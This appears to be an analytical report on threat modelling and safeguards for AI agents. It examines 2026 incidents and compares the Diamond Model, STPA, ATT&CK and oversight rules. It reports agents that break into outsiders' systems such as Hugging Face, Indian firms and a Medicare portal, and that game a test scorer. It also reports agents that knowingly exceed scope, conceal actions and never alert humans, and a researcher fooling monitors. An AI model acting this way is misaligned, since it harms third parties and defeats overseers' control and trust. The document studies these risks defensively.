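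The clearest examples of unintended victims are Indian organisations. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies had told it about agents that exceeded their tasks during tests and read confidential records on these organisations' live systems. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* cites an unnamed official who said the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

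One agent working with information from an American company ended up in the systems of an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did back-office work for that company. In another case, agents came across passwords that an Indian business had stored without encryption. Even if the Noida firm had listed everyone with a reason to attack it, it might not have thought of a research project involving one of its customers. None of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions themselves.

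Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has apologised for an agent that hacked the Australian government's Medicare portal. The article calls the agent "rogue", which suggests that no person ordered the attack, but that word alone is weak evidence of who chose the target.

CERT-In also investigated attacks in which criminals deliberately used freely available AI tools to make money. A victim may have trouble telling these attacks from the accidental intrusions, because both can begin with a stranger using an exposed password. They differ in what the person behind them wanted, which the victim's records may not show.

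### Whether the test conditions explain the harm

These tests give good support to the view that a person is behind every AI harm. The testers asked agents to hack, switched off filters, and sometimes set tasks with no legitimate solution. If they had done any of these things differently, some of the harm would probably not have occurred. AISI also says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In ordinary use, the accidents described earlier, such as the deletion of Grigorev's course database, mainly harmed the person or company using the agent.

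But no single condition was present in every incident. AISI gave its agents open internet access and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and told them which approach to use, but they still attacked an outsider. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks don't explain every incident.

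AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison of models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If permissive conditions were enough to produce the behaviour, the models would probably differ less.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The nine runs were not independent, since some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online. The other models may also have been less capable rather than better behaved.

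Most of OpenAI's agents didn't attack anyone either. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the total. However, of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined the attack. Contact with other agents seems to have mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had not intended them to have any. (Agents that were already trying to cheat were also more likely to find the board, so contact may not explain all of the difference.)

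Providing the opportunity for a harmful act is different from choosing it, as with the bookkeeper who stole from a client. The test conditions explain why the agents could cause harm, and partly why they looked for harmful routes, but not why Hugging Face, or a particular volunteer on an open-source project, became the target.

### Whether the agents knew they had gone too far

The best evidence against the human-actor reading is that some agents recognised an act as out of scope and did it anyway. One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

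The incidents only partly fit Degioanni's suggestion that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling gaps people left in their instructions. That may well be true of AISI's tests, where nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. But the OpenAI agents had an instruction that ruled out other approaches, and they discussed it at length while looking for ways around it. Some agents in both sets of tests also tried to evade checks or conceal what they had done.

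A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity on Hugging Face was malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person. The agents could therefore apply limits, though they did so very unevenly. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but that none tried to do so.

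The investigators checked only 10 to 30 records for signs that agents understood they were out of scope, so they can't say how common this understanding was. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what caused its behaviour. And an agent can know that an act breaks the rules of a test without understanding that it will affect real people. AISI says it has mixed evidence on whether its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it cannot be certain when they did.

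Even so, it is hard to call the whole attack on Hugging Face a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, in which the system lacks a crucial fact. At least some of the agents wrote that fact down and then continued.

These incidents may not be typical, because companies and governments chose which cases to describe in detail. By 30 October, the security company Manifold had recorded 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. An outsider probably could not fill in a complete row of the table below for most of the 59 incidents.

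| Incident | Who set the goal | Who picked the target | Who picked the means | Who knew | Would screening the user have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Attackers | Attackers | Mostly the agent | Attackers | Possibly |
| Ten-hour company breach | Attacker | Apparently the attacker | Largely the agents | Attacker | Possibly |
| Cathedral's attack on Anthropic | Cathedral | Cathedral | Largely the agents | Cathedral | Probably not |
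| "knaithe", automated part | Attacker | Agent, after its first attempt failed | Agent | Attacker, at least in outline | Only if many providers had refused him |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI staff | Agents | Agents | No person at OpenAI, as far as the evidence shows; some agents knew it was out of scope | No |
| AISI's July tests | AISI staff | Agents | Agents | No person at AISI until the alert; unclear for the agents | No |
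| AISI's GPT-6 Astra simulation | AISI staff | Agent (simulated target) | Agent | Unclear for the agent | No |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Evaluators | Agents or a faulty set-up | Agents | Unclear | No |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Apparently the agent | Apparently the agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Indian organisations, test cases | Testers | Apparently the agents | Agents | Apparently no person until the AI companies' reviews | No |

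## Which methods of threat analysis still work

After an incident, investigators can try to work out who picked the target and who knew. Security analysts have to consider these questions beforehand, so they write a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to whom. Most established methods start from a person who wants something. Some still work for an AI agent if the analyst changes one input, but others stop giving useful answers.

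### The Diamond Model

Analysts have used the Diamond Model of intrusion analysis since 2013 to organise what they know about a break-in. The model has four corners: the adversary, the adversary's capability, the infrastructure (such as servers, accounts and addresses) and the victim. A fact about one corner can help analysts fill in another. If the payroll fraudster rents a server, investigators can look for other firms that the server contacted, and they may be able to trace him through his rental payment.

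Bollinger and colleagues used the Diamond Model to profile a "non-human threat actor", filling it in for two hypothetical agents. They chose it because it relies on what analysts can observe and still works when information is missing. An analyst who knows the infrastructure and the victim can leave the adversary corner partly blank, which helps when nobody can question the adversary.

The first is a power-seeking agent, which escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money wherever it can, regardless of whom it takes them from. The capability and infrastructure corners work much as they would for a criminal gang, because the agent also has to get computers from somewhere. The adversary corner changes most. The agent has no associates to map and no ideology that would explain its aims, and it might do in hours what takes a gang weeks. However, it does have a lineage, meaning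 the company that built it, the training that shaped it and the job it was doing when it escaped. Investigators can trace this lineage early on, but doing so becomes harder once the agent has its own infrastructure.

The second threat model is institutional compromise, in which an organisation gives an agent legitimate access and the agent pursues its targets too far. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry whose logistics agent reroutes supplies to improve its efficiency scores. The agent gives its supervisors plausible reasons, and the ministry discovers during a conflict that forward units are short of supplies. Attribution is easy because everyone knows which system did it, but the infrastructure corner is nearly useless because the ministry authorised every login. There was no intrusion and perhaps no single event to investigate, and the victim is also the operator. An analyst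 could fill in all four corners correctly and still not know whether anything had gone wrong, since that depends on whether the agent's decisions still served the ministry.

Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that AI systems already had every capability that institutional compromise requires, but had not fully shown those a power-seeking agent would need. They described how institutional compromise could turn into power-seeking if an authorised agent started acquiring outside resources, and cited assessments that deployed systems could not yet do this by themselves. A month later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went part of the way, starting with legitimate access and ending up using other people's accounts. However, they were test systems and were trying to cheat on a test rather than to sustain themselves.

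Some of the practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed doubted that any model of human attackers would help. One called the analogy "more restrictive than helpful", pointing out that analysts who discover a new Russian-backed group can draw on decades of writing about what it might want, but have nothing comparable for a rogue agent. Bollinger and colleagues reply that this objection applies more to an escaped agent than to one like the ministry's, which has stated objectives and a known chain of command.

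The Hugging Face attack gives their reply some support. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had read the published paper about the test and came to believe, wrongly, that a judge would fail them for cheating. An analyst who had read the same paper could have guessed that the agents might try to learn how the scoring worked, but would have found it much harder to guess that they would look for the answer at Hugging Face.

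### Insider-threat analysis

The ministry's agent resembles a disloyal employee more than an outside attacker, and companies have a separate method for analysing threats from employees. An analyst lists what each employee can access, considers what might lead them to abuse it (debts or a grievance, for example), and watches for changes in their usual behaviour. Shah and colleagues follow the same approach when they advise treating a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider.

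Access is easier to analyse for an agent than for a person, because a company can in principle list every permission it has given. An agent has no obvious equivalent of a person's debts or grievances. An agent's usual behaviour is a less reliable guide than a person's, because the company can replace the underlying model. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that an upgrade changes an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Comparing an agent with its peers may not help either, since they often run on the same model and could share the same bad tendency.

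One exercise suggests that an AI agent is in some ways easier to catch than a human insider. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A human insider can plan silently, whereas the models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR therefore thinks it would be very hard for current models to do what its researcher did. Monitors would lose this advantage if future models could plan without writing anything down.

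### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses AI agents using the detective's trio of means, motive and opportunity. It defines means as the harmful actions agents could take, motive as whether they might attempt them, and opportunity as whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored agents.

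METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

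The evidence on means was mixed. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

Motive is the hardest of the three to apply to an agent. METR treated it much as the thin account of intent does, by looking at what agents did and not at what they felt. It also gave little weight to staged tests like the blackmail scenario. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it did something that could have fooled the user even on closer review.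 No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that agents given hard tasks routinely cheat or overreach to complete them, or to appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

This conclusion held up well in July, when agents given impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face for a test score. METR had also found that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. The July attack doesn't test that finding, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

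People who studied the July attack described its motive differently. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they may not have thought of this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reported a month later that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so as to trick it. Both accounts rule out malice, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers might stop an agent that is looking for them, but it would not stop one that is trying to trick the scorer.

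According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, to find out how the agents' "motives" arose from training and deployment. OpenAI has done some of this for the July attack. It reviewed the main model's training and found tasks in which the model had earned a reward after probing systems it was not meant to touch. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. Investigators can look for an agent's motive in its training record, much as a detective looks into a suspect's past, but outsiders rarely get to see that record.

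METR's access also came with conditions. Any company could have left the exercise without METR disclosing it, and the companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't use the assessment to tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

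### Catalogues of attack techniques

Much security work focuses more on attackers' methods than on their motives. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (what a step is for, such as staying inside a network) and techniques (how attackers do it). Analysts note which techniques an attack involved, and defenders check which ones they would detect. The catalogue is based on intrusions by people, but much of it applies to agents too, because a stolen password causes the victim the same problem whether a person or an agent uses it. OpenAI says the agents in July behaved in ways that investigators have seen in coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors.

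Bollinger and colleagues found one important gap in ATT&CK, which has a tactic for evading defences but none for an agent that gives its supervisors a convincing account of its work while hiding how much it is doing. They propose adding a tactic called "Capability Concealment". Outside attackers rarely need it because they don't report to the people they attack.

A related method, the Cyber Kill Chain, divides an attack into successive phases, from reconnaissance to the final objective. Bollinger and colleagues consider it the least transferable of the methods they examined, because an agent may not work in that order. In July, hundreds of agents tried different routes at once and shared their discoveries with one another. OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack will be linear.

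MITRE also has a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, which includes prompt injection. It suits cases like the Bankr theft, where a thief turned other people's agents to his own use. But the AI system is mainly the target in ATLAS, so the catalogue is less useful when an agent does harm that no attacker prompted.

Analysts can also use a catalogue to quantify risk by dividing an attack into steps, estimating the chance that each step succeeds, and combining the estimates. Carlucci and colleagues say that organisations have done this for cyber misuse with ATT&CK, but that every stage of the method fails for loss of control. There is no agreed list of steps, there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and tests of whether agents will attempt harmful acts are too immature to rely on. The July attack has since provided one well-documented sequence of steps, but analysts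 can't calculate a rate of catastrophes from a single case that was not catastrophic.

### Uplift studies

Uplift studies estimate s₁ − s₀ in the misuse formula by comparing people with and without an AI system. The comparison needs people who are attempting the harmful task. If an agent does something that no person was attempting, there is no control group and nobody to uplift.

A researcher could set s₀ to zero and measure how often the agent succeeds by itself, but that would measure only its capability, which METR calls "means". ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measured this. OpenAI used it to find out the most its models could do and to decide what safeguards they needed. The scores could indicate what a criminal might achieve with such a model, but not whether the model would attack a stranger without being asked, as it did during the test.

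Uplift studies remain necessary because some people still want to do harm. OpenAI expects criminals to copy what its agents did and use it against targets of their choice.

### Counting agent runs

The misuse formula counts ill-intentioned people. A counterpart for unsanctioned actions counts agent runs:

Expected harm = M × u × s × L

M is the number of agent runs, u is the chance that a run includes a harmful unsanctioned action, s is the chance that the action succeeds, and L is the loss when it does. In the terms used earlier for contrived tests, u is d × h, where d is how often a harmful step would help and h is how often the agent then takes it.

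Suppose, with invented numbers, that businesses start a million agent runs a year, one run in 100,000 attempts a harmful action (u), 20 per cent of attempts succeed (s), and each success causes 50,000 dollars of harm (L). On average, the agents attempt ten harmful actions and two succeed, so the expected harm is 100,000 dollars. If businesses start ten million runs the next year and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to a million dollars. The users could all be honest, in which case catching criminals would not reduce the harm. If the developer made its model half as likely to attempt a harmful action in the second year, the expected harm would still rise fivefold, to 500,000 dollars.

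The harm could also grow faster than use. Carlucci and colleagues point out that as agents produce more work, the same reviewers must divide their attention among more of it. If the tenfold increase in runs overloaded reviewers so much that s rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected harm would be two million dollars, twenty times the original figure.

The formula gives an average, which can mislead when agents influence one another. Suppose a company runs agents in batches of 1,000, and on average 10 runs in each batch include a harmful action. If the runs are independent, almost every batch will contain a few such actions, and the company will soon notice. But suppose the agents in a batch can communicate, and all 1,000 take a harmful action in 1 batch out of 100, while none do in the other 99. The average is still 10 per batch, but a company that watched 50 batches would have about a 60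 per cent chance of seeing no harmful actions (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). The July attack was closer to the second case, because hundreds of agents reproduced what one of them had discovered.

The value of u is the least certain part. It depends on what people ask an agent to do and under what conditions, as well as on the model. In AISI's July tests, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, included an unsanctioned action. At that rate, a million ordinary runs a year would produce 82,000 such actions, but AISI was testing hacking under permissive conditions, which probably raised d, h or both, and its runs were not independent.

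OpenAI's figures show how much conditions can affect what agents do. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software set-up that its customers get.

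That last figure comes from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it can't be used as a conversion rate. AISI's 8 per cent divided by a hundred would still be a rate for agents assigned to attack computers, which very few people ask agents to do.

Records of ordinary use, by contrast, come from the right conditions but aren't a representative sample. Bollinger and colleagues cite the Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Dividing 698 by 183,000 doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour, because people are more likely to post a conversation in which something strange happened. METR's 44 incidents don't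 give a rate either, because there is no count of the runs they were drawn from. METR also chose some of them because they were interesting, and took 21 from reports by Anthropic, which may simply disclose more than other companies. Estimating u would require a random sample of ordinary runs, which only developers and deployers can draw.

### Hazard analysis without an adversary

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries have long dealt with accidents in which every part worked. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of controlling the system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose STPA partly because an AI system can lead to harm even when it works exactly as its developer trained it to.

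An analyst begins with the losses people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the accountant's firm, a loss might be that someone reads confidential salary files, and the hazard is that her agent can open files other than the invoices. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The IT department sets permissions, the accountant gives instructions, the agent works on the files, and logs and reports go back to the people in charge.

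Next, the analyst lists unsafe control actions. Someone may fail to act, take a wrong action, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. For example, the IT department might never withdraw an old permission, or the accountant might stop the agent only after it has opened the salary files. Finally, the analyst looks for what could cause each one, such as a log that nobody reads until the next morning. The analyst can do all of this without deciding whether the agent wanted anything.

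Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One unsafe control action they found was the safety team shutting the agent down only after it had done damage. They suggested that the team might see the danger but have to wait for approval, or that the warning might arrive late or get lost.

Researchers combined STPA with two related methods. They used one to examine developers' published safety frameworks and found that the frameworks do not name who has the authority to pause or restrict an agent. They used the other to look for ways safeguards could weaken while everyone does their job. One danger was that the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring, so gradually relaxing those policies weakens all four together.

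In the earlier example of three safeguards, independent failures led to 12 or 13 harmful events in 100,000 runs. If one lax policy makes all three safeguards fail together in 1 run in 200, the same number of runs produces 500 harmful events.

These methods don't tell a company what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they lacked the internal data to estimate how likely or severe each one was. They also say different analysts would probably draw different diagrams. The method also takes effort, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) calls for further work on its costs and benefits before anyone decides whether developers should adopt it. A more basic gap is that Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement and say they have not fully dealt with systems with several agents or no single controller.

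### The Hugging Face attack analysed both ways

The July attack is a good case for comparing the Diamond Model with STPA, because OpenAI's technical report covers both the attack and the decisions that came before it. The Diamond Model gives this:

| Corner | Entry for the July attack |
|---|---|
| Adversary | About 700 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, in a test that OpenAI had started |
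| Capability | Finding unknown flaws in software, combining them, and sharing the results |
| Infrastructure | OpenAI's research computers, logins exposed on the internet, and outside accounts and services |
| Victim | Hugging Face, and to a lesser extent OpenAI and users of other companies' services |

The infrastructure corner was the most useful because it helped the companies discover that they were investigating the same attack, through the same kind of clues that analysts would have followed to a human gang. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins, and its own investigators had found the same account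 and the name of an OpenAI server.

The adversary corner is much less informative. An analyst who writes "OpenAI" would next look for a motive, but OpenAI had none. "AI agents" is accurate, but it covers hundreds of programs with no leader and doesn't show how anyone could have stopped them.

An STPA table for the same events has no adversary. Analysts normally use the method before an accident, so this one has the benefit of hindsight:

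| Who could act | Control action | How it was unsafe | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who built the test environment | Limit what each agent could reach | Many agents shared one login | Staff intended it only for fetching software, but agents also used it to leave one another messages |
| Staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May | Warn those in charge of incident response | The warning was missing or ineffective | Those leaders did not know the board's significance even in early July |
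| Responders on call, 27 June | Stop the test | They advised that this was not required | They had traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test |
| OpenAI, 7 July | Restart the hacking tests | It restarted them too early | It had fixed known flaws, but other ways out remained |
| The agents | Report an impossible task, or the attack itself | None of them did | Training had sometimes rewarded finding a way round |
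| OpenAI, from 11 July | Stop the agents | It acted about nine days after the attack began | The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems |

This table contains several points at which OpenAI could have prevented the attack, one of them two weeks before it began. None of them appears in the diamond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded from the technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The decision of 27 June probably looked more reasonable at the time, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave suspiciously.

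The last row is also some evidence that STPA can help beforehand. The month before the attack, Carlucci and colleagues listed a late shutdown, with a delayed warning as a possible cause. The prediction was fairly general and one of many, so it deserves only moderate credit. They did not foresee that agents would recruit one another. Their diagram has a single box for the agent, so it has no place for messages between agents. To anticipate the July attack, an analyst would have had to draw at least two agents and ask what could pass between them.

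Which method is more useful depends partly on who is using it. Hugging Face could fill in most of the diamond from its own records, but it could not have written the STPA table, because it did not know what OpenAI's staff had seen or decided. OpenAI could have drawn up most of the table before July without knowing which company its agents would attack.

The table below compares the methods under the three views of where the harm comes from.

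| Method | A person is behind the harm | An AI agent is the threat actor | No single actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Model | Works as intended | Infrastructure and capability still help; the agent's lineage replaces associates and ideology | Weak, especially when there was no intrusion |
| Insider-threat analysis | Works for employees | Works for access; usual behaviour is a poor guide after a model change | Misses harm that arises while everyone behaves normally |
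| Means, motive and opportunity | Works as intended | Works if motive means an observed tendency, ideally traced to training | Weak, because it assumes that someone attempts the harm |
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | Work as intended | ATT&CK covers most techniques but not misleading a supervisor; ATLAS helps if someone attacks the agent | ATLAS covers prompt injection; neither covers fading oversight |
| Uplift studies | Measure what the AI adds | Measure only capability | Little use |
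| Formula for agent runs | Leaves out intended harm | Works if someone can measure u in ordinary use | Gives an average but not how runs combine |
| STPA | Finds chances to stop an attack, but not the attacker's next target | Works if the agent appears in the diagram as a controller | The best fit, if the diagram includes links between agents |

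## Which rules and safeguards still work

Safeguards against AI harm can act on the user, on the model and its surroundings, on the people who supervise it, or on the organisations that build and run it. Most depend on at least one of the human-actor model's five assumptions, and some stop working entirely when that assumption fails. For example, checking customers' identities does nothing to prevent harm from an agent that its own developer is testing. Limits on what an agent can reach apply whether a criminal has hijacked it or it chooses a harmful action itself, so they protect against both.

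### Checking and restricting users

AI companies have four main ways of keeping bad actors away from their models:

- Identity checks establish who a customer is. They look for someone with a harmful aim and assume that turning him away prevents the harm (leverage). They also need enough attribution to connect an account with a real person.
- Usage policies forbid certain uses. They rely on choice, since a policy can only influence someone who decides what the system will do.
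- Account bans rely on leverage but need little attribution.
- Restricted access reserves the most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers. It relies on uplift, because withholding a tool from a criminal helps only if he can't do as well without it.

None of these could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the users were OpenAI's own researchers. Developers also lift their restrictions for such users. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 was a similar case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own staff, criminals can't rent it, but user checks then have no effect on any of its use.

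These measures are still necessary against directed attacks. The spies behind GTG-1002 depended on a company that could close their accounts. Bans work less well against someone with several providers, like the attacker "knaithe", who had access to at least five Chinese models. Suppose five providers each have a 90 per cent chance of recognising and refusing an attacker. If those chances are independent, he still gets a model 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). He could also download a model and run it himself, and then no provider could ban him. Refusals still slow him down, and the accounts he opens may give investigators a lead.

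Identity checks can also be hard to carry out, and checking a customer's intentions is harder still. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers. Access returned on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls.

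### Whether misuse safeguards also stop the agent

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. They designed both mainly to prevent misuse. Whether these safeguards also stop an agent's own harmful acts depends on what triggers them.

A safeguard that only checks the request will miss many of these acts. OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to research medical spending, which no sensible refusal policy would block. The agent took the harmful step later, without being asked. Developers can train a model to reject harmful steps that nobody requested, but the gap Anthropic found in Claude's safety training suggests that a model doesn't learn this automatically from refusing bad requests.

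A classifier that judges actions has a better chance of working, because breaking into a server looks much the same whether a person or an AI decided to do it. However, the incidents of 2026 are poor evidence of how well such classifiers work, because OpenAI and AISI had both switched off the relevant filters. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with the set-up its customers use suggest that the ordinary safeguards around a model matter a lot, but the experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from the filters.

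Blocking all hacking would have spoiled the testers' measurements, but a filter could let the agent attack the practice programs and still block attacks on any address outside the practice network. So a developer can remove a misuse safeguard for a test and keep a safeguard against the agent leaving the test.

This solution suits hacking tests better than open-ended research. An agent that studies medical spending has to visit many websites, and the approved list might well have included the Medicare portal, since it publishes the kind of figures the agent was looking for. The safeguard would then have to judge how the agent behaved on a site it was allowed to visit.

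### Permissions, monitoring and shutdown

Permissions and isolation don't rely on any of the five assumptions. An agent that cannot open the salary files cannot leak them, whether the attempt comes from a thief, the agent itself or an unlucky combination of events. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI tried to isolate its agents. A criminal who runs his own agent also sets its permissions, so only his victims' restrictions can stop him.

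Two proposals in the US Congress concern controls of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the AI INSIGHT Act, which is meant to help federal agencies find the agents running on their networks, limit each agent's permissions to the minimum for its task, monitor its behaviour and turn it off if something goes wrong. Its sponsor, Matt Van Epps, called every agent "a new potential target for adversaries", a reason that fits the human-actor model. The same controls would also help if the agent itself chose to do something harmful, which is the worry that supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act start from. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act's two sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced it in September. They want the government's standards institute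 to write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions. People who disagree about who the threat actor is can therefore support much the same controls.

Monitoring gets harder as the number of runs grows. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. As an invented example, suppose a company checks one billion runs, 50 of which contain a real break-in. Its monitor catches all 50 but also raises a false alarm in 1 run in 100,000. That makes 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. Staff who can investigate 100 alarms a day would need more than three months to check them all. A company can therefore have a complete record of a break-in and not know about it for weeks.

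Shutdown works only if someone can stop the agent in time, whereas the human-actor model assumes that stopping the person stops the harm. AISI stopped the agent within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack because it did not know that its own agents were responsible, so a better off switch would not have helped during that time.

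### People in the loop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does.

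The rule is not yet in force. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The accountant's agent, which reconciles invoices, probably falls outside all of these. If so, Article 14 would not apply to it, even though it can read her colleagues' passwords. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to operate largely without people.

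Mitchell and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They argue that supervising an agent makes a person worse at supervising it, in roughly these steps:

1. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking for approval.
2. The user gets used to approving and stops paying close attention.
3. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes.
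4. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the agent learns to produce what a tired person will approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.
5. This makes careful review harder still.

The third step comes from a 1983 paper on industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that an operator who steps in only when an automatic system fails will be out of practice when it does. The fourth step is the most important addition because it doesn't require anyone to want weaker oversight. A developer only has to measure approval instead of the careful checking it needs.

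Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. The most relevant study they cite found that experienced programmers who supervised coding agents relied on the agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. They also cite programmers' complaints about losing concentration, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. Much of their other evidence comes from chatbots and older forms of automation. They don't report how many harmful actions reviewers catch before and after months of supervising an agent, which is the most important figure for their argument. The first two steps therefore seem well supported, the third plausible, and the fourth mostly a prediction.

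Critics may say that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action that is part of a longer plan. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part, but doubt that more text will help a person who has stopped reading.

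In the Hugging Face attack, a supervisor who spent ten seconds reading each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files would have needed about 194 hours, or 24 eight-hour days. Human approval could still have worked for a few decisions, such as whether to contact any outside system. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend defining what an agent may do without approval and saving people's attention for choices that need judgement.

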